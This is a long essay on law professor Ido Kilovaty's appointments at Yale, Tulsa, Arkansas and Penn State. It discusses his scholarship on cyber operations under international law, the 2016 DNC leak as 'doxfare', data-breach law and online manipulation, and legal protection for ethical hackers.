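# Ido Kilovaty: career and scholarship in cybersecurity and international law

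## Education, fellowships and law school posts

Ido Kilovaty is a professor of law at Penn State Dickinson Law. He writes about cybersecurity, computer crime, online manipulation, and how international law applies when one state hacks another or uses computer networks to meddle in its politics. He joined the University of Tulsa's law faculty in 2018, then moved to the University of Arkansas School of Law and later to Penn State. Many online profiles still list him at Tulsa.

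His best-known articles deal with politically motivated leaks ("Doxfare"), ethical hacking of smart devices ("Freedom to Hack"), the covert steering of people's choices online ("Legally Cognizable Manipulation") and whether tricking a generative AI system is a computer crime ("Hacking Generative AI"). In these articles he generally takes a legal rule that predates the technology and asks which harms it misses.

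### Degrees and the Haifa fellowship

Kilovaty earned an LL.B. (Bachelor of Laws), the undergraduate degree that is the usual route into the legal profession in Israel, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He then earned an LL.M. (Master of Laws), which usually takes a year after a first law degree, at the University of California, Berkeley. His S.J.D. (Doctor of Juridical Science), from Georgetown University Law Center in Washington, is a research doctorate earned chiefly by writing a dissertation. It differs from the J.D., the three-year professional degree that most American lawyers hold. *Cybersecurity law scholar Ido Kilovaty joins TU Law*, the University of Tulsa's notice of his first faculty appointment, lists these three degrees and mentions no J.D.

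Kilovaty started his first job at Yale before he finished his doctorate. Just Security's *Ido Kilovaty*, a contributor profile on a website about national security law, must date from around 2016, since it describes three of his articles as forthcoming that fall. He was then an S.J.D. candidate at Georgetown and a fellow at Yale Law School. He had the degree by the time of Harvard Law Review's *Ido Kilovaty*, an author page from shortly before July 2018, so he finished it between about 2016 and mid-2018.

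Before Yale he held a fellowship at the University of Haifa, in its Minerva Center for the Rule of Law under Extreme Conditions, which studies how law copes with wars, disasters and other emergencies. The three forthcoming articles came out of his work there and appeared in law and technology journals at Columbia, Michigan and Duke. One concerns civilians who take part in hostilities by hacking, another peacetime espionage through computer networks, and the third whether a merely disruptive cyber operation can count as an "attack" under the laws of war. All three are about international law, mostly the law of armed conflict, a field far from the criminal procedure he later taught.

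### Two years at Yale

Kilovaty was a Research Scholar in Law at Yale Law School for two years, starting around the middle of 2016, counting back from his start at Tulsa. While there, he was also a Cyber Fellow at the Center for Global Legal Challenges, which works on international law, and a Resident Fellow at the Information Society Project, which studies law and information technology. Only his tie to the Information Society Project is known to have lasted. *School of Law Welcomes Three New Faculty Members and One Visiting Professor*, the University of Arkansas' notice of his later move there, still lists him as an affiliated fellow of the project, years after he left Yale.

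He helped teach "The Law & Technology of Cyber Conflict", a Yale course open to both law students and computer science majors. He also developed and ran a larger project on cyber conflict, a collaboration between the law school and Yale's Department of Computer Science that brought together lawyers, policymakers and technical experts. According to the Harvard Law Review page, its purpose was to bridge the gap between the legal and technical sides of cybersecurity, but biographical notes seldom record whether such projects achieved anything. The course is firmer evidence of what he was doing, because a class that includes computer scientists has to be accurate about the technology as well as the law.

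Kilovaty's *Availability's Law* (2020) builds on a distinction familiar to security engineers, between the confidentiality of data (who can read it), its integrity (whether anyone has altered it) and its availability (whether its users can get at it when they need it). He argues that lawyers have protected the first two and neglected the third.

Kilovaty also wrote for a wider audience during his Yale years, when the Harvard Law Review Blog published two of his essays. In the first, from December 2017, he attacked the Federal Communications Commission's repeal of net neutrality, the policy that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. The second, "Data Breach Through Social Engineering", appeared in March 2018, during the uproar over Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had obtained the personal data of some 50 million Facebook users. Social engineering is the security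 term for getting information by deceiving people instead of breaking into machines. He also published short pieces in *Lawfare*, *Just Security*, *WIRED* and *TechCrunch*.

### Tulsa

Kilovaty joined Tulsa's law school in July 2018 as Frederic Dorwart Endowed Assistant Professor of Law. His first courses were to be cybersecurity law, internet law and international law. During the 2018-19 academic year, he was also a Cybersecurity Policy Fellow in the Cybersecurity Initiative at New America, a think tank in Washington.

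Tulsa later gave him a second named professorship. The University of Tulsa's *TU Law professor explores the role of U.S. and international law*, an article about the threat of Russian interference in the 2020 presidential election, identifies him as the inaugural Zedalis Family Fund Professor of Law. Rex Zedalis, a former member of the law faculty, had created the post to promote good teaching and scholarship at the college. Kilovaty seems to have held it alongside the Dorwart title, since the University of Arkansas lists his last position at Tulsa as Frederic Dorwart and Zedalis Family Fund Associate Professor of Law. That title also shows that he had since been promoted to associate professor.

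Around 2020 he taught cybersecurity law and policy, computer crime law, international law and technology law. The courses Tulsa listed when it hired him did not include a separate one on computer crime.

The election article applies the subjects of all those courses to foreign interference. Kilovaty told the University of Tulsa that no single branch of law could deal with the problem. International law forbids some interference. Criminal law offers a limited deterrent, and his example was Special Counsel Robert Mueller's indictment of 12 Russians over the hacking of the Democratic National Committee, which he thought showed both the strengths and the weaknesses of domestic prosecution. Cybersecurity law can help prevent intrusions by rewarding good security practice and penalizing neglect, so that voting machines have fewer flaws to exploit.

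The university also published a tribute from Oona Hathaway, a professor of international law at Yale, who called him "one of the most exciting voices in the country on cyberlaw". The tribute is only modest evidence of his standing, since it is publicity and he had been a fellow at Yale. Hathaway also singled out his technical knowledge along with his grasp of the law, and the course with the computer scientists supports that.

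### Arkansas and Penn State

Arkansas hired Kilovaty to teach Criminal Law, Criminal Procedure, Cybersecurity and Cyber Crime. The announced courses did not include international law, which he had taught throughout his time at Tulsa. He probably moved in the summer of 2023. The university's announcement is undated, but it mentions the coming fall, and an online copy of the law school's news, *University of AR School of Law*, places it next to the July 2023 bar examination results and a symposium from that autumn. A copied news list is weak evidence for a date.

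Kilovaty's rank was associate professor, according to the University of Arkansas School of Law's *Faculty Directory* and Lawfare's contributor profile, *Ido Kilovaty*. The announcement welcoming him and two colleagues uses the term "professors of law" loosely.

Kilovaty almost certainly moved to Penn State, where he holds the rank of professor, in 2025. The Arkansas directory lists him alongside Sarah Cravens, an associate dean who joined that faculty in January 2025, according to her speaker's biography for the Oklahoma JET Conference, so Arkansas was still listing him that month or later. In August 2025, Penn State Dickinson Law announced ten new faculty members for the 2025-26 academic year, two of them professors of law. Kilovaty's entry on the school's website appears among items from the same weeks, close to one that Penn State Dickinson Law's *Faculty Impact* dates to August 18, 2025.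 This evidence doesn't establish his exact start date, but it is consistent with an arrival for the 2025-26 year and makes a much earlier one unlikely.

Kilovaty's current employer is Penn State, whose profile of him describes Arkansas as a place where he taught before. Older profiles still show his earlier posts. New America lists him at Tulsa, while the Arkansas directory and an undated Lawfare profile list him at Arkansas. SSRN, the online repository where legal scholars post their papers, lists both Arkansas and Penn State and gives an Arkansas contact address first.

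### Fields of research

Kilovaty's field changed gradually, according to the biographical notes published with his writing. In about 2016 he listed his subjects as international cybersecurity law, the law of armed conflict and national security law. Two years later he had added privacy law and dropped the law of armed conflict. When he moved to Arkansas, he listed cybersecurity law, computer crime law, and technology regulation at home and abroad. His Lawfare biography lists only cybersecurity law and cybercrime.

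He continued to write about international law. The research portal at Penn State includes five book chapters that he published between 2021 and 2024, all about what states may do to each other, or to each other's citizens, through computer networks. The last two, on attacks against large data sets as a use of force and on the meaning of coercion in cyberspace, appeared in December 2023 and April 2024, after his probable move to Arkansas. He had added domestic computer crime to this older interest, and it took over much of his teaching.

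Three bodies of law recur in this work. The international law rule of non-intervention forbids a state to use coercion to interfere in matters that another state may decide freely, such as its choice of government or its economic policy. Data-breach law consists of the statutes and court decisions that determine what an organization owes to people whose personal information has escaped its control. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030, is the main federal anti-hacking statute in the United States. Its core offense is using a computer, or a part of one, without authorization or beyond the authorization one has.

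## International law and state cyber operations: work from 2016 to 2024

Most of Kilovaty's international work is about the uncertainty over which rules of international law, if any, state cyber operations break, first in wartime and then in peacetime. The uncertainty arises because a state can shut down another country's banks for a week, or publish a political party's private mail, without firing a shot or sending anyone across a border.

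### Three articles on war and espionage

The law of war restrains "attacks" more tightly than other military activity. An army may not aim an attack at civilians or launch one that would do them excessive harm compared with the military gain. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". If switching off civilian computers is not violence, these limits don't apply to it.

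In *Virtual Violence* (2016), Kilovaty argues that a seriously disruptive cyber operation during an armed conflict is an act of violence even if it causes no deaths or physical damage. He opens with the Ukrainian blackout of December 2015, when hackers got into the power grid's control systems and cut off electricity to hundreds of thousands of people. Whether a disruption is serious enough to count as violence would depend on how essential the target is to daily life, how many people and organizations lose the service, and how long the effects last.

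Kilovaty was arguing against the *Tallinn Manual*, a restatement of the law by experts convened by NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia. Most of those experts counted loss of function as damage if the repair required new physical parts. They disagreed about whether needing to reinstall an operating system also counted. On the stricter view, a flood of traffic that kept a country's banks offline for a month would not be an attack, because no physical parts would need replacing.

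Part of Kilovaty's argument depends on the meaning of the word "violence", and this part is weak. The English dictionary definition he cites is mostly about physical force. He points out that the French text of the treaty has equal authority and that a French dictionary's definition includes moral coercion. But that definition concerns pressuring a person to do a particular thing, which a power cut need not do.

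The argument from the treaty's purpose is better. The protocol exists to protect civilians from military operations, and the law already restricts chemical and biological weapons, which release no kinetic force. Kilovaty also uses a comparison from Robin Geiß and Henning Lahmann, who argue that, on a narrow reading, a commander must count one wrecked civilian car as collateral damage but may ignore millions of households cut off from the internet.

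Cordula Droege of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had warned that too broad a reading would make an interruption of email or online shopping count as an attack. Kilovaty's three criteria partly answer her concern. But elsewhere in the article he writes that violence in cyberspace is any kinetic or disruptive effect, which weakens the criteria because it would cover every outage.

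Kilovaty argues that if disruption can be an attack, people who write malicious code have a "duty to code humanely", which means the code must be able to tell military targets from civilian ones. His example is Stuxnet, the worm that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant. It spread to many other computers but did damage only where it found Siemens systems with a particular configuration. He concedes that Stuxnet was destructive as well as disruptive, and that nobody used it in an armed conflict. It is good evidence that code can be designed this way, but it does little to show that states think the law requires it.

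UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, reports that states still interpret "attack" differently and disagree about whether digital data is an "object" under the law of war. In 2016, Kilovaty sided with those who think data is an object. His later chapter on large data sets examined the problem under another branch of law, the rules on the use of force.

His second 2016 article, on "direct participation in hacktivities", concerns the people who carry out cyber operations. Civilians are immune from attack unless they take a direct part in hostilities. Wallace, Reeves and Powell (2021), in *Direct Participation in Hostilities in the Age of Cyber*, give several reasons why more civilians now do so, including the privatization of warfare and civilians' growing role in its technology. Under the ICRC's guidance, whether an act counts as direct participation depends on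 whether it does enough harm, whether it does so directly, and whether the person meant it to help one side against the other.

Harm to other civilians passes that threshold only if it is physical. Citing the hacktivities article, Kilovaty writes that a civilian hacker who merely disrupts services for other civilians keeps the immunity, however wide the outage. He treats this as a gap and a reason for states to accept a broader idea of violence. He doesn't dwell on the risk that, if the broader idea carried over to the rule on civilians, a volunteer who knocked websites offline could become a lawful target for a missile. The problem is now practical, since civilian hackers are active in several armed conflicts and some work closely with state forces, according to Rodenhäuser's *Civilian hackers in war* (2026).

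*World Wide Web of Exploitations*, also from 2016, asks how international law treats peacetime spying through computer networks. The usual answer is that such spying is not unlawful in itself, although the method may be. CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage* takes this position from the second edition of the *Tallinn Manual*. In 2018, Kilovaty took a similar view, arguing that a state that only copies another's data has not intervened in its affairs, but that the break-in may violate its sovereignty. By then he was more interested in what happens when spies publish the data they took.

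### The leak of 2016 and the rule against intervention

On July 22, 2016, days before the Democratic convention, WikiLeaks published nearly 20,000 emails from seven officials of the Democratic National Committee (DNC). Some of the emails confirmed that the committee, which claimed to be neutral, had favored Hillary Clinton over Bernie Sanders, and its chairwoman resigned. On October 7, an hour after the *Washington Post* released a damaging recording of Donald Trump, WikiLeaks published emails from John Podesta, Clinton's campaign chairman. It released another 8,000 DNC emails on the Sunday before the election. US intelligence agencies concluded that President Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to influence the election.

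Kilovaty had a draft of *Doxfare* by April 2, 2017. The published article (Kilovaty, 2018) uses the title word for an operation in which a state breaks into foreign computers, takes private data in bulk and releases it to influence another state's affairs. He also includes the dispute over blame that follows. In 2016, for example, an online persona called Guccifer 2.0, supposedly Romanian, claimed responsibility for hacking the Democratic National Committee and later turned out to be Russian.

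The legal test for violating the non-intervention rule comes from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*. The court held that the United States had unlawfully intervened in Nicaragua by financing and training an armed opposition group. Under the court's reasoning, the interference must bear on a matter that each state may decide freely, and it must use "methods of coercion".

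The leak easily meets the first element, because how a country chooses its president is clearly a protected matter. Coercion is harder to show. International law has no official definition of it, but a standard treatise describes intervention as "forcible or dictatorial", or as otherwise depriving the state of control over the matter. In 2016 nobody threatened the United States or demanded anything of it. Publishing the emails changed no ballots, and voters who read them, or read about them, made up their own minds.

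That looks more like persuasion, which the second *Tallinn Manual* excludes from coercion, along with criticism and propaganda. Most of the manual's experts thought that secretly altering another state's electronic ballots would be intervention, though a few doubted that anyone can coerce a state that doesn't know it is under pressure. The experts split on a case much closer to the DNC leak, in which one state publishes another's domestic intelligence records to start a political crisis and the victim adopts a policy it would otherwise have rejected.

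Kilovaty also argues that the old test suits computer networks badly because states seldom issue ultimatums before cyberattacks. Threatening a particular attack gives the victim a chance to repair the weakness or disconnect the system, which tends to make the attack useless, so states have good reason to act in secret.

Other scholars had tried to keep the coercion requirement but broaden it. Steven Barela argued that disrupting a free election is coercive because a state cannot do without one. Sean Watts proposed considering which state interests an operation affects, how large its effects are and how many people they reach. Kilovaty has some sympathy for Watts's approach but thinks writers who simply applied the existing rule to the leak left out the difficult part of the analysis.

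### Disruption in place of coercion

Kilovaty proposes treating disruption as an alternative to coercion. Doxfare would be an unlawful intervention when a foreign power disrupts a protected process and the victim state suffers severe consequences. Coercive acts would remain unlawful. Intent and what he calls invasiveness also help to identify wrongful cases. Intent separates an intervention from an accident, while invasiveness covers how much time, knowledge and money the intruder invested and whether there was a break-in.

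The 2016 leak fits the intent criterion well, since each release came when it could hurt Clinton most. Invasiveness is harder to judge. The hackers got Podesta's emails with one deceptive message, after a technician trying to warn Podesta's aide mistakenly called it "legitimate". A simple trick can do as much political damage as a sophisticated intrusion, so the intruder's effort is a doubtful guide to severity.

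The leak's severity is even harder to judge. It led to protests and a resignation, but the party still nominated Clinton and the election took place on schedule. Kilovaty says only that attacks drawing on the emails may have swayed the result. He leaves the full list of factors to state practice and case-by-case judgment. The leak is plainly the kind of act he has in mind, but whether it was disruptive enough is debatable.

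An obvious objection to dropping the requirement of coercion is that states try to influence one another all the time. They criticize, broadcast, lobby and pay for civic programs abroad, and some of this is quite disruptive, but it is lawful because it is not coercive. Without the requirement, a government could denounce any embarrassing foreign report before an election as an intervention. Lori Damrosch argued in 1989 that some political activity across borders is legitimate because it supports political participation, and she included financial help to parties where local law allows it.

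Kilovaty replies that Damrosch did not consider activity that disrupts a legitimate process and serves only the intervening power. This distinction does little to support his argument, because most foreign influence serves the state that pays for it. He also notes that she said after the leak that the line between benign influence and prohibited intervention had always been something of a gray area.

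A stronger reply is that Kilovaty's category is narrow. Doxfare requires a hack, a bulk release of private data and a severe disruption, and a speech or a grant involves no hack. He also excludes propaganda and disinformation, however hostile. Ordinary influence is therefore unlikely to fall under his rule, but the rule also doesn't cover the inflammatory social media posts of the same Russian campaign or any profiling of voters behind such messages.

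His historical comparison is more troublesome. In 1956 the United States obtained, through Israeli intelligence, the secret speech in which Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes, and President Eisenhower agreed to send it to the *New York Times*. There was no hack, so this was not doxfare, but one power still released another's genuine political secret to its own advantage. Kilovaty distinguishes the DNC leak by its volume, by the lower risk to spies and by its purpose, which was to spread distrust and discredit a candidate rather than expose atrocities. Volume may affect how much disruption follows, but the risk to spies has little to do with whether the other state was wronged. Purpose matters, but governments will disagree about it. A Sanders supporter could reasonably have thought the public deserved to know about the DNC's bias.

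If doxfare were considered unlawful, a victim state could take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break international law but are allowed in order to make an offender stop. The victim would first have to show which state was responsible and, normally, demand an end to the operation and give notice of its response. Kilovaty admits that proof is hard to get and that hasty retaliation could lead to escalation. If no state was behind the hackers, the victim could only insist that the country they worked from take reasonable steps against them.

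The word "doxfare" has had some later use, for instance in the title of Liu's *Doxfare as a Tool for Strategic Deterrence* (2023). Kilovaty kept returning to the problem of coercion, first in a 2019 essay, "The Elephant in the Room: Coercion", and then in an April 2024 book chapter, "Rethinking coercion in cyberspace". Between the two, he tried an approach that avoids the concept of coercion altogether.

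### What states would owe people abroad

The rule on intervention protects states, but many victims of state hacking are companies and private individuals. In *An Extraterritorial Human Right to Cybersecurity*, Kilovaty (2020) gives the example of Sony Pictures. Hackers allegedly linked to North Korea attacked the company over a comedy about killing Kim Jong-un. The attack set off a national security crisis, but arguably no state lost its freedom to decide anything. Kilovaty proposes starting from the people affected and their human rights, such as privacy, freedom of expression and self-determination. Sony's employees have human rights, although the company itself has few or none.

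The obstacle is jurisdiction. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state owes these rights to individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The UN committee that oversees the treaty interprets this to include anyone within the state's "power or effective control", even abroad. The European Court of Human Rights used a similar standard under its own convention when it held that Britain should have investigated the deaths of Iraqi civilians during British operations in Basra.

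American officials have resisted such readings. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, wrote in 2010 that a duty to protect people living under another government could produce conflicting legal authorities. He was willing to accept narrower obligations in exceptional cases of effective control.

Even the generous reading fails for hacking. It covers a soldier who controls a person at a checkpoint, but someone who reads a stranger's email from another continent controls neither the stranger nor the territory the stranger is in. The *Tallinn Manual* experts could not agree on whether anything short of physical control is enough. Kilovaty proposes asking instead whether the foreign state controls people's ability to enjoy their rights, an approach he calls "post-territoriality". Russia had no duty to respect the privacy of the DNC's officials on a strictly territorial reading, but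 it could have had one under Kilovaty's approach, and nobody would need to prove coercion.

Under this duty, a state could still interfere with someone's privacy abroad if the law provided for it, the aim was legitimate and the means were proportionate. Human rights law also obliges states to take reasonable steps to protect people from third parties, which Kilovaty values because the general law between states gives little guidance on how to secure anything. He also wants a new right to protection against cyberattacks in general, because governments drafted the existing rights before most of the technology existed.

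Kilovaty's test for jurisdiction may be too easy to pass. Anyone who successfully interferes with a right has some control over its enjoyment at that moment, so the test would exclude hardly any cases. That may be tolerable for a duty to leave people alone, but it is much harder to accept for a duty to protect them, which could extend to strangers anywhere whom a state has the technical means to help. Kilovaty expects governments to accept his view eventually because their own citizens are exposed to foreign hacking. But the governments with the best hackers would also give up the most, and they would have to justify foreign surveillance that they now treat as largely unregulated.

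### Companies as makers of international rules

While states argued, technology companies started drafting their own rules. In *Privatized Cybersecurity Law* (2020), Kilovaty looks at three proposals. In February 2017, Microsoft called for a Digital Geneva Convention to protect civilians from state cyberattacks. In April 2018, thirty-four companies announced the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a set of four principles. The third proposal is a "Cyber Red Cross", a body that would help victims, investigate attacks and say who was behind them.

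In August 2016, Kilovaty and Itamar Mann proposed a cybersecurity treaty modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. By 2020, Kilovaty thought states were largely incapable of agreeing on such law because they have different capabilities and fears, and some regard free speech online as a danger in itself.

Kilovaty grants that the companies have good reasons to step in. Researchers have shown that attackers can hack cars, pacemakers and insulin pumps, and customers who feel unsafe lose trust in the whole industry. But keeping that trust is also a commercial interest, which words like "peace" and "humanitarian" make easy to overlook. He tests the proposals against democratic legitimacy, transparency, privacy, neutrality and parity. Voters can remove a government that negotiates a bad treaty, but they have no such power over Microsoft. Neutrality is a particular problem for a Cyber Red Cross,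 because governments would have to trust its findings about which of them had attacked whom.

He sees the same drift inside the companies' own services, where Amazon settles disputes between buyers and sellers and Facebook planned a "Supreme Court" for decisions about content. He calls the companies "legislators" of global cybersecurity law, which goes further than his examples support. The Tech Accord is a promise by the firms that signed it, and a Digital Geneva Convention would bind only the governments that joined. The companies' power lies in writing the first draft of the rules, and there may be no competing draft because states are deadlocked.

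## Online manipulation, device security and availability: domestic law articles from the Tulsa years

In *Legally Cognizable Manipulation*, Kilovaty (2019) turns from international law to American data-breach law and addresses the profiling of voters, which his proposed ban on doxfare does not cover. A harm is "cognizable" when courts will accept it as grounds for a claim. Kilovaty wants courts to accept political manipulation as one of the harms that can follow when personal data reaches people who should not have it.

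### From personal data to tailored messages

Kilovaty is concerned with those who want data for what it reveals about people, rather than for financial theft. With enough data and software to find the patterns, they can infer someone's personality traits, a practice called psychographic profiling. If the profile suggests that a voter frightens easily, a campaign can send that voter alarming stories about crime, true or false, and send the neighbors something else. Kilovaty argues that political groups, internet companies and foreign adversaries increasingly work this way, and that it threatens autonomy, privacy and democracy.

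Kilovaty says that courts in data-breach cases mostly look for identity theft or fraud that has already happened. He thinks this defeats the purpose of the law. A company knows much more than its customers about how well it guards their data, and data-breach law is supposed to narrow that gap and protect customers from the consequences of risks they cannot see. If those consequences now include manipulation, he argues, the law should cover it too.

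In his view, data-breach law would offer some protection until legislators write the new rules that will eventually be needed. Legislation may take a long time. Brescia (2022), in *Privacy's "Three Mile Island" and the Need to Protect Political Privacy*, looks back at four years in which some social media companies took voluntary measures but little else changed.

Extending liability for lost data from identity theft to manipulation is harder than it looks. In both cases the organization that lost the data would answer for what a stranger did with it. But a fraud victim can point to a charge on a bank statement, while a voter who received a tailored message has no comparable record and might have voted the same way without the message.

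### Manipulation as hidden influence

Kilovaty's account of manipulation centers on the use of personal data with intent to exploit people's weaknesses. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation more exactly, as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting vulnerabilities in how that person decides. They call influence covert if the target is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it.

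Manipulation differs from persuasion, which offers reasons a person can weigh, and from coercion, which leaves only one sensible option, because both of those happen in the open. Lying is one kind of manipulation because it plants a false belief, but a manipulator can also play on fears or mental shortcuts without lying. Only some nudges, which are small changes in how choices appear, are manipulative. A nutrition label helps people think. A cafeteria that puts the healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulating its customers, though the benefit may justify it.

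Under this definition, an openly alarming campaign ad is not manipulation if viewers can tell what it is meant to do, even if the campaign chose its audience carefully. Kilovaty's broader account could count it as manipulation because the ad exploits a weakness. Courts would probably need the narrower definition, because ordinary campaigns also appeal to fear and parties have long sorted voters into groups.

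Kilovaty's proposal deals with outsiders who obtain data improperly but does little about the platforms that hold most of it. It would not cover one of the examples Susser and colleagues give. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertising. If it had, it would have been using its own data on its own service, so no data would have leaked and data-breach law would not apply.

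The idea of hidden influence also suggests a good argument for using data-breach law. Susser and colleagues point out that people can usually adjust for an influence once they know about it, and breach notices already tell people that somebody has their data. A notice that a political consultancy had used their data to guess their personalities would make voters more suspicious of the next ad, and nobody would have to prove damage in court.

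### Cambridge Analytica as a test

The Cambridge Analytica data came from a personality quiz that Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, ran through a Facebook app. About 270,000 people installed the app. Facebook at the time also let apps collect data about users' friends, so Kogan obtained information on many more people: 50 million according to the first reports, and as many as 87 million according to Facebook's later estimate. It was mostly profile details, birthdays, home towns and the pages people had liked. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, against Facebook's rules, and the firm claimed it could design ads to suit voters' personality traits.

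Facebook denied that this was a data breach, since nobody had broken into its systems or stolen a password. The title of Kilovaty's March 2018 essay, "Data Breach Through Social Engineering", equates deceiving users with a break-in. That description fits the people who took the quiz, if they didn't know where their answers would go. It fits their friends less well, because Facebook's own settings had exposed their data without anyone deceiving them or even asking them anything.

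Bambauer (2019) agrees that the friends never accepted the quiz's terms, but argues that treating their lack of consent as a legal injury would be a major departure from American law and would have far-reaching effects that conflict with what consumers now expect.

Even if the Cambridge Analytica episode was a breach in the ordinary sense, it may not have been one under state statutes. Almost every state requires organizations to notify people after a breach, but only if it exposes "personal information", which usually means a name combined with something like a credit card number. A list of liked pages is valuable for profiling voters but nearly useless for stealing from a bank account. *Everything Is Not Terminator*, an article on the use of state law against deceptive AI, calls it unclear whether the Cambridge Analytica data included the necessary combinations.

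Kilovaty's proposal therefore needs a wider definition of personal information and a wider idea of harm. He called for both in a later article, *Psychological Data Breach Harms* (2021), which argues that breaches cause serious emotional and mental suffering and that the law overlooks it. He adds that companies often need not disclose a breach that is unlikely to cause financial loss.

Facebook users who wanted to sue over Cambridge Analytica had a much better chance with a claim of invasion of privacy than with one of identity theft. In 2019 a federal judge in California allowed much of a lawsuit by users against Facebook to proceed, holding that the disclosure of their private information was an injury in itself. The users did not have to show at that stage that anyone had changed their minds. Facebook's parent company, Meta, later settled for $725 million.

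### Standing to sue

Anyone who sues in a federal court must have standing, which requires an actual injury. The Supreme Court had made standing hard to establish in privacy cases before Kilovaty's article appeared. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), it held that lawyers and journalists who feared government surveillance lacked standing because they could not show that the surveillance was "certainly impending". In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), it held that breaking a privacy statute does not automatically injure the person the statute protects.

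*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) went further. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The court held that only the 1,853 people whose reports had been sent to businesses could claim damages for the false alerts. The other alerts had stayed in TransUnion's files. An injury must be concrete, which for intangible harms means that it must closely resemble one that American courts have traditionally recognized. A risk of future harm alone is not enough for damages.

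Facebook users whose data went to Cambridge Analytica have a fair case under this test if they complain about disclosure. Their data reached a third party, and courts have long allowed claims for publicizing private facts or intruding on someone's private affairs. The claim is much weaker if the injury is manipulation. A user whose profile never led to a message is in much the same position as the people whose alerts stayed in the files. A user who did receive a message would still have to show that it was based on the profile and that it had some effect. Manipulation also has no obvious traditional equivalent. Fraud is the closest, but it requires a false statement, and a tailored message can be true.

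So a claim that relied on Kilovaty's theory would probably fail, and the claim that could survive doesn't need it. He could reasonably reply that the fault lies with the court. Schwartz (2024), in *Privacy Standing*, calls the historical test "faux-historical" and argues that it weakens Congress's power to legislate. Citron and Solove (2021), in *Privacy Harms*, list loss of autonomy among the privacy harms that courts should recognize, which is close to what Kilovaty wants. They revised the article after *TransUnion*, and the published version, Citron and Solove (2022), criticizes both that decision and *Spokeo* for letting courts override Congress's judgment about what counts as harm.

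The law can also be enforced outside federal court. State courts generally do not require proof of standing, according to Citron and Solove, but a user might still lose there because the claim itself requires proof of harm. Government agencies can act without a private plaintiff, though they have the resources for only a handful of cases a year. Kilovaty's proposal probably has its best chance with state legislatures and attorneys general, who could define manipulation as a harm and act on it themselves.

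### Whether covert persuasion works

Kilovaty cites the "efficacy" of current techniques as one reason manipulation is an immediate danger. Cambridge Analytica's own claims are weak evidence of that efficacy, because the firm was selling the service and had reason to exaggerate.

The effect would also be hard to measure. Voters can't report an influence they never noticed, and a survey of opinions would miss the effect if an advertiser wanted to keep people from voting rather than change their opinions.

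Even a small average effect could matter in a close election, so evidence of one would justify a regulator's concern. But that evidence is a poor basis for individual damages, because no particular voter could show that the message made the difference.

Some scholars would avoid the question of effectiveness. Taylor Owen told Canadian legislators, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that they should not base regulation on whether one company's methods had worked. He preferred general protections, such as people's right to consent to the use of their data and to know how it is used. Martin (2022), in *Manipulation, Privacy, and Choice*, would regulate firms that are merely in a position to manipulate. Either approach would also cover platforms' use of their own data, which Kilovaty's does not, but both would need new rules, while he was trying to use existing law.

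### Legal room for ethical hackers

Kilovaty's other 2019 article, *Freedom to Hack*, argues that people who look for security flaws in smart devices in order to get them fixed should not have to fear prosecution or lawsuits.

He blames the poor security of these devices on a market failure. Buyers of a connected camera care about its price and features and can't easily judge its security, so manufacturers have little reason to spend money on security. Many of the victims are neither buyers nor sellers. In October 2016, attackers used hijacked devices to overwhelm Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and people on the East Coast could not reach many popular sites. The hijacked cameras kept working normally, so their owners had no reason to complain.

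Outside researchers can fill part of this gap. In 2015, they took control of a Jeep's steering and brakes through its entertainment system, and Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. But two federal laws put these researchers at legal risk. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, including the software in a car or a toaster. Under the CFAA, good intentions are no defense to unauthorized access. Kilovaty calls this "strict liability", which is slightly imprecise because the access itself must be intentional.

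The Library of Congress can grant exemptions from the DMCA's ban every three years. In 2015 it granted one for good-faith security research on consumer devices, land vehicles and certain medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration had opposed the exemption, fearing that tampering with medical devices would endanger patients. Kilovaty welcomes the exemption but finds it too narrow. It leaves out devices made for businesses or governments, it requires a "controlled environment" without defining the term, and it applies only if the research breaks no other law, including the CFAA.

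His main remedy is for the Justice Department to publish guidelines on when it will prosecute security researchers under the CFAA. He also wants a consistent procedure for reporting flaws, and he wants manufacturers to build devices that can receive security updates, since finding a flaw is pointless if nobody can repair it.

Kilovaty acknowledges that it is hard to tell good hackers from bad ones when both use the same tools. He would ask whether a hacker reported the flaw responsibly or exploited it, and whether the methods did more damage than finding it required. He treats "weaponizing" a flaw (building a working means of attack) as a sign of bad intent. Yet he also describes manufacturers who dismissed reported flaws as "theoretical" until researchers published the details, so a researcher may have to build a working attack to be believed.

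Bret McDanel's case, one of Kilovaty's own examples, raises another difficulty. McDanel told his employer about a flaw in its messaging service, and the company did nothing. He then emailed a warning to about 5,600 of its customers and received a 16-month prison sentence. The Justice Department later admitted its mistake and asked an appeals court to reverse the conviction. McDanel's warning let customers protect themselves, but it also alerted any criminals among them to the flaw. Guidelines that protected only researchers who report privately to the manufacturer would not have helped him.

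The Justice Department adopted something close to Kilovaty's remedy in May 2022, when it told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That policy doesn't bind companies, which can still sue researchers under the act.

### The neglect of availability

A device or network can also stop working without exposing any of its users' data. The federal government's definition of cybersecurity includes the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Goldfoot quotes this definition in *Cybersecurity as a Legal Problem* and finds it incomplete. In *Availability's Law*, Kilovaty argues that the law in practice neglects availability. He is mainly concerned with ransomware, which locks up data until the owner pays, and with denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic until it stops responding.

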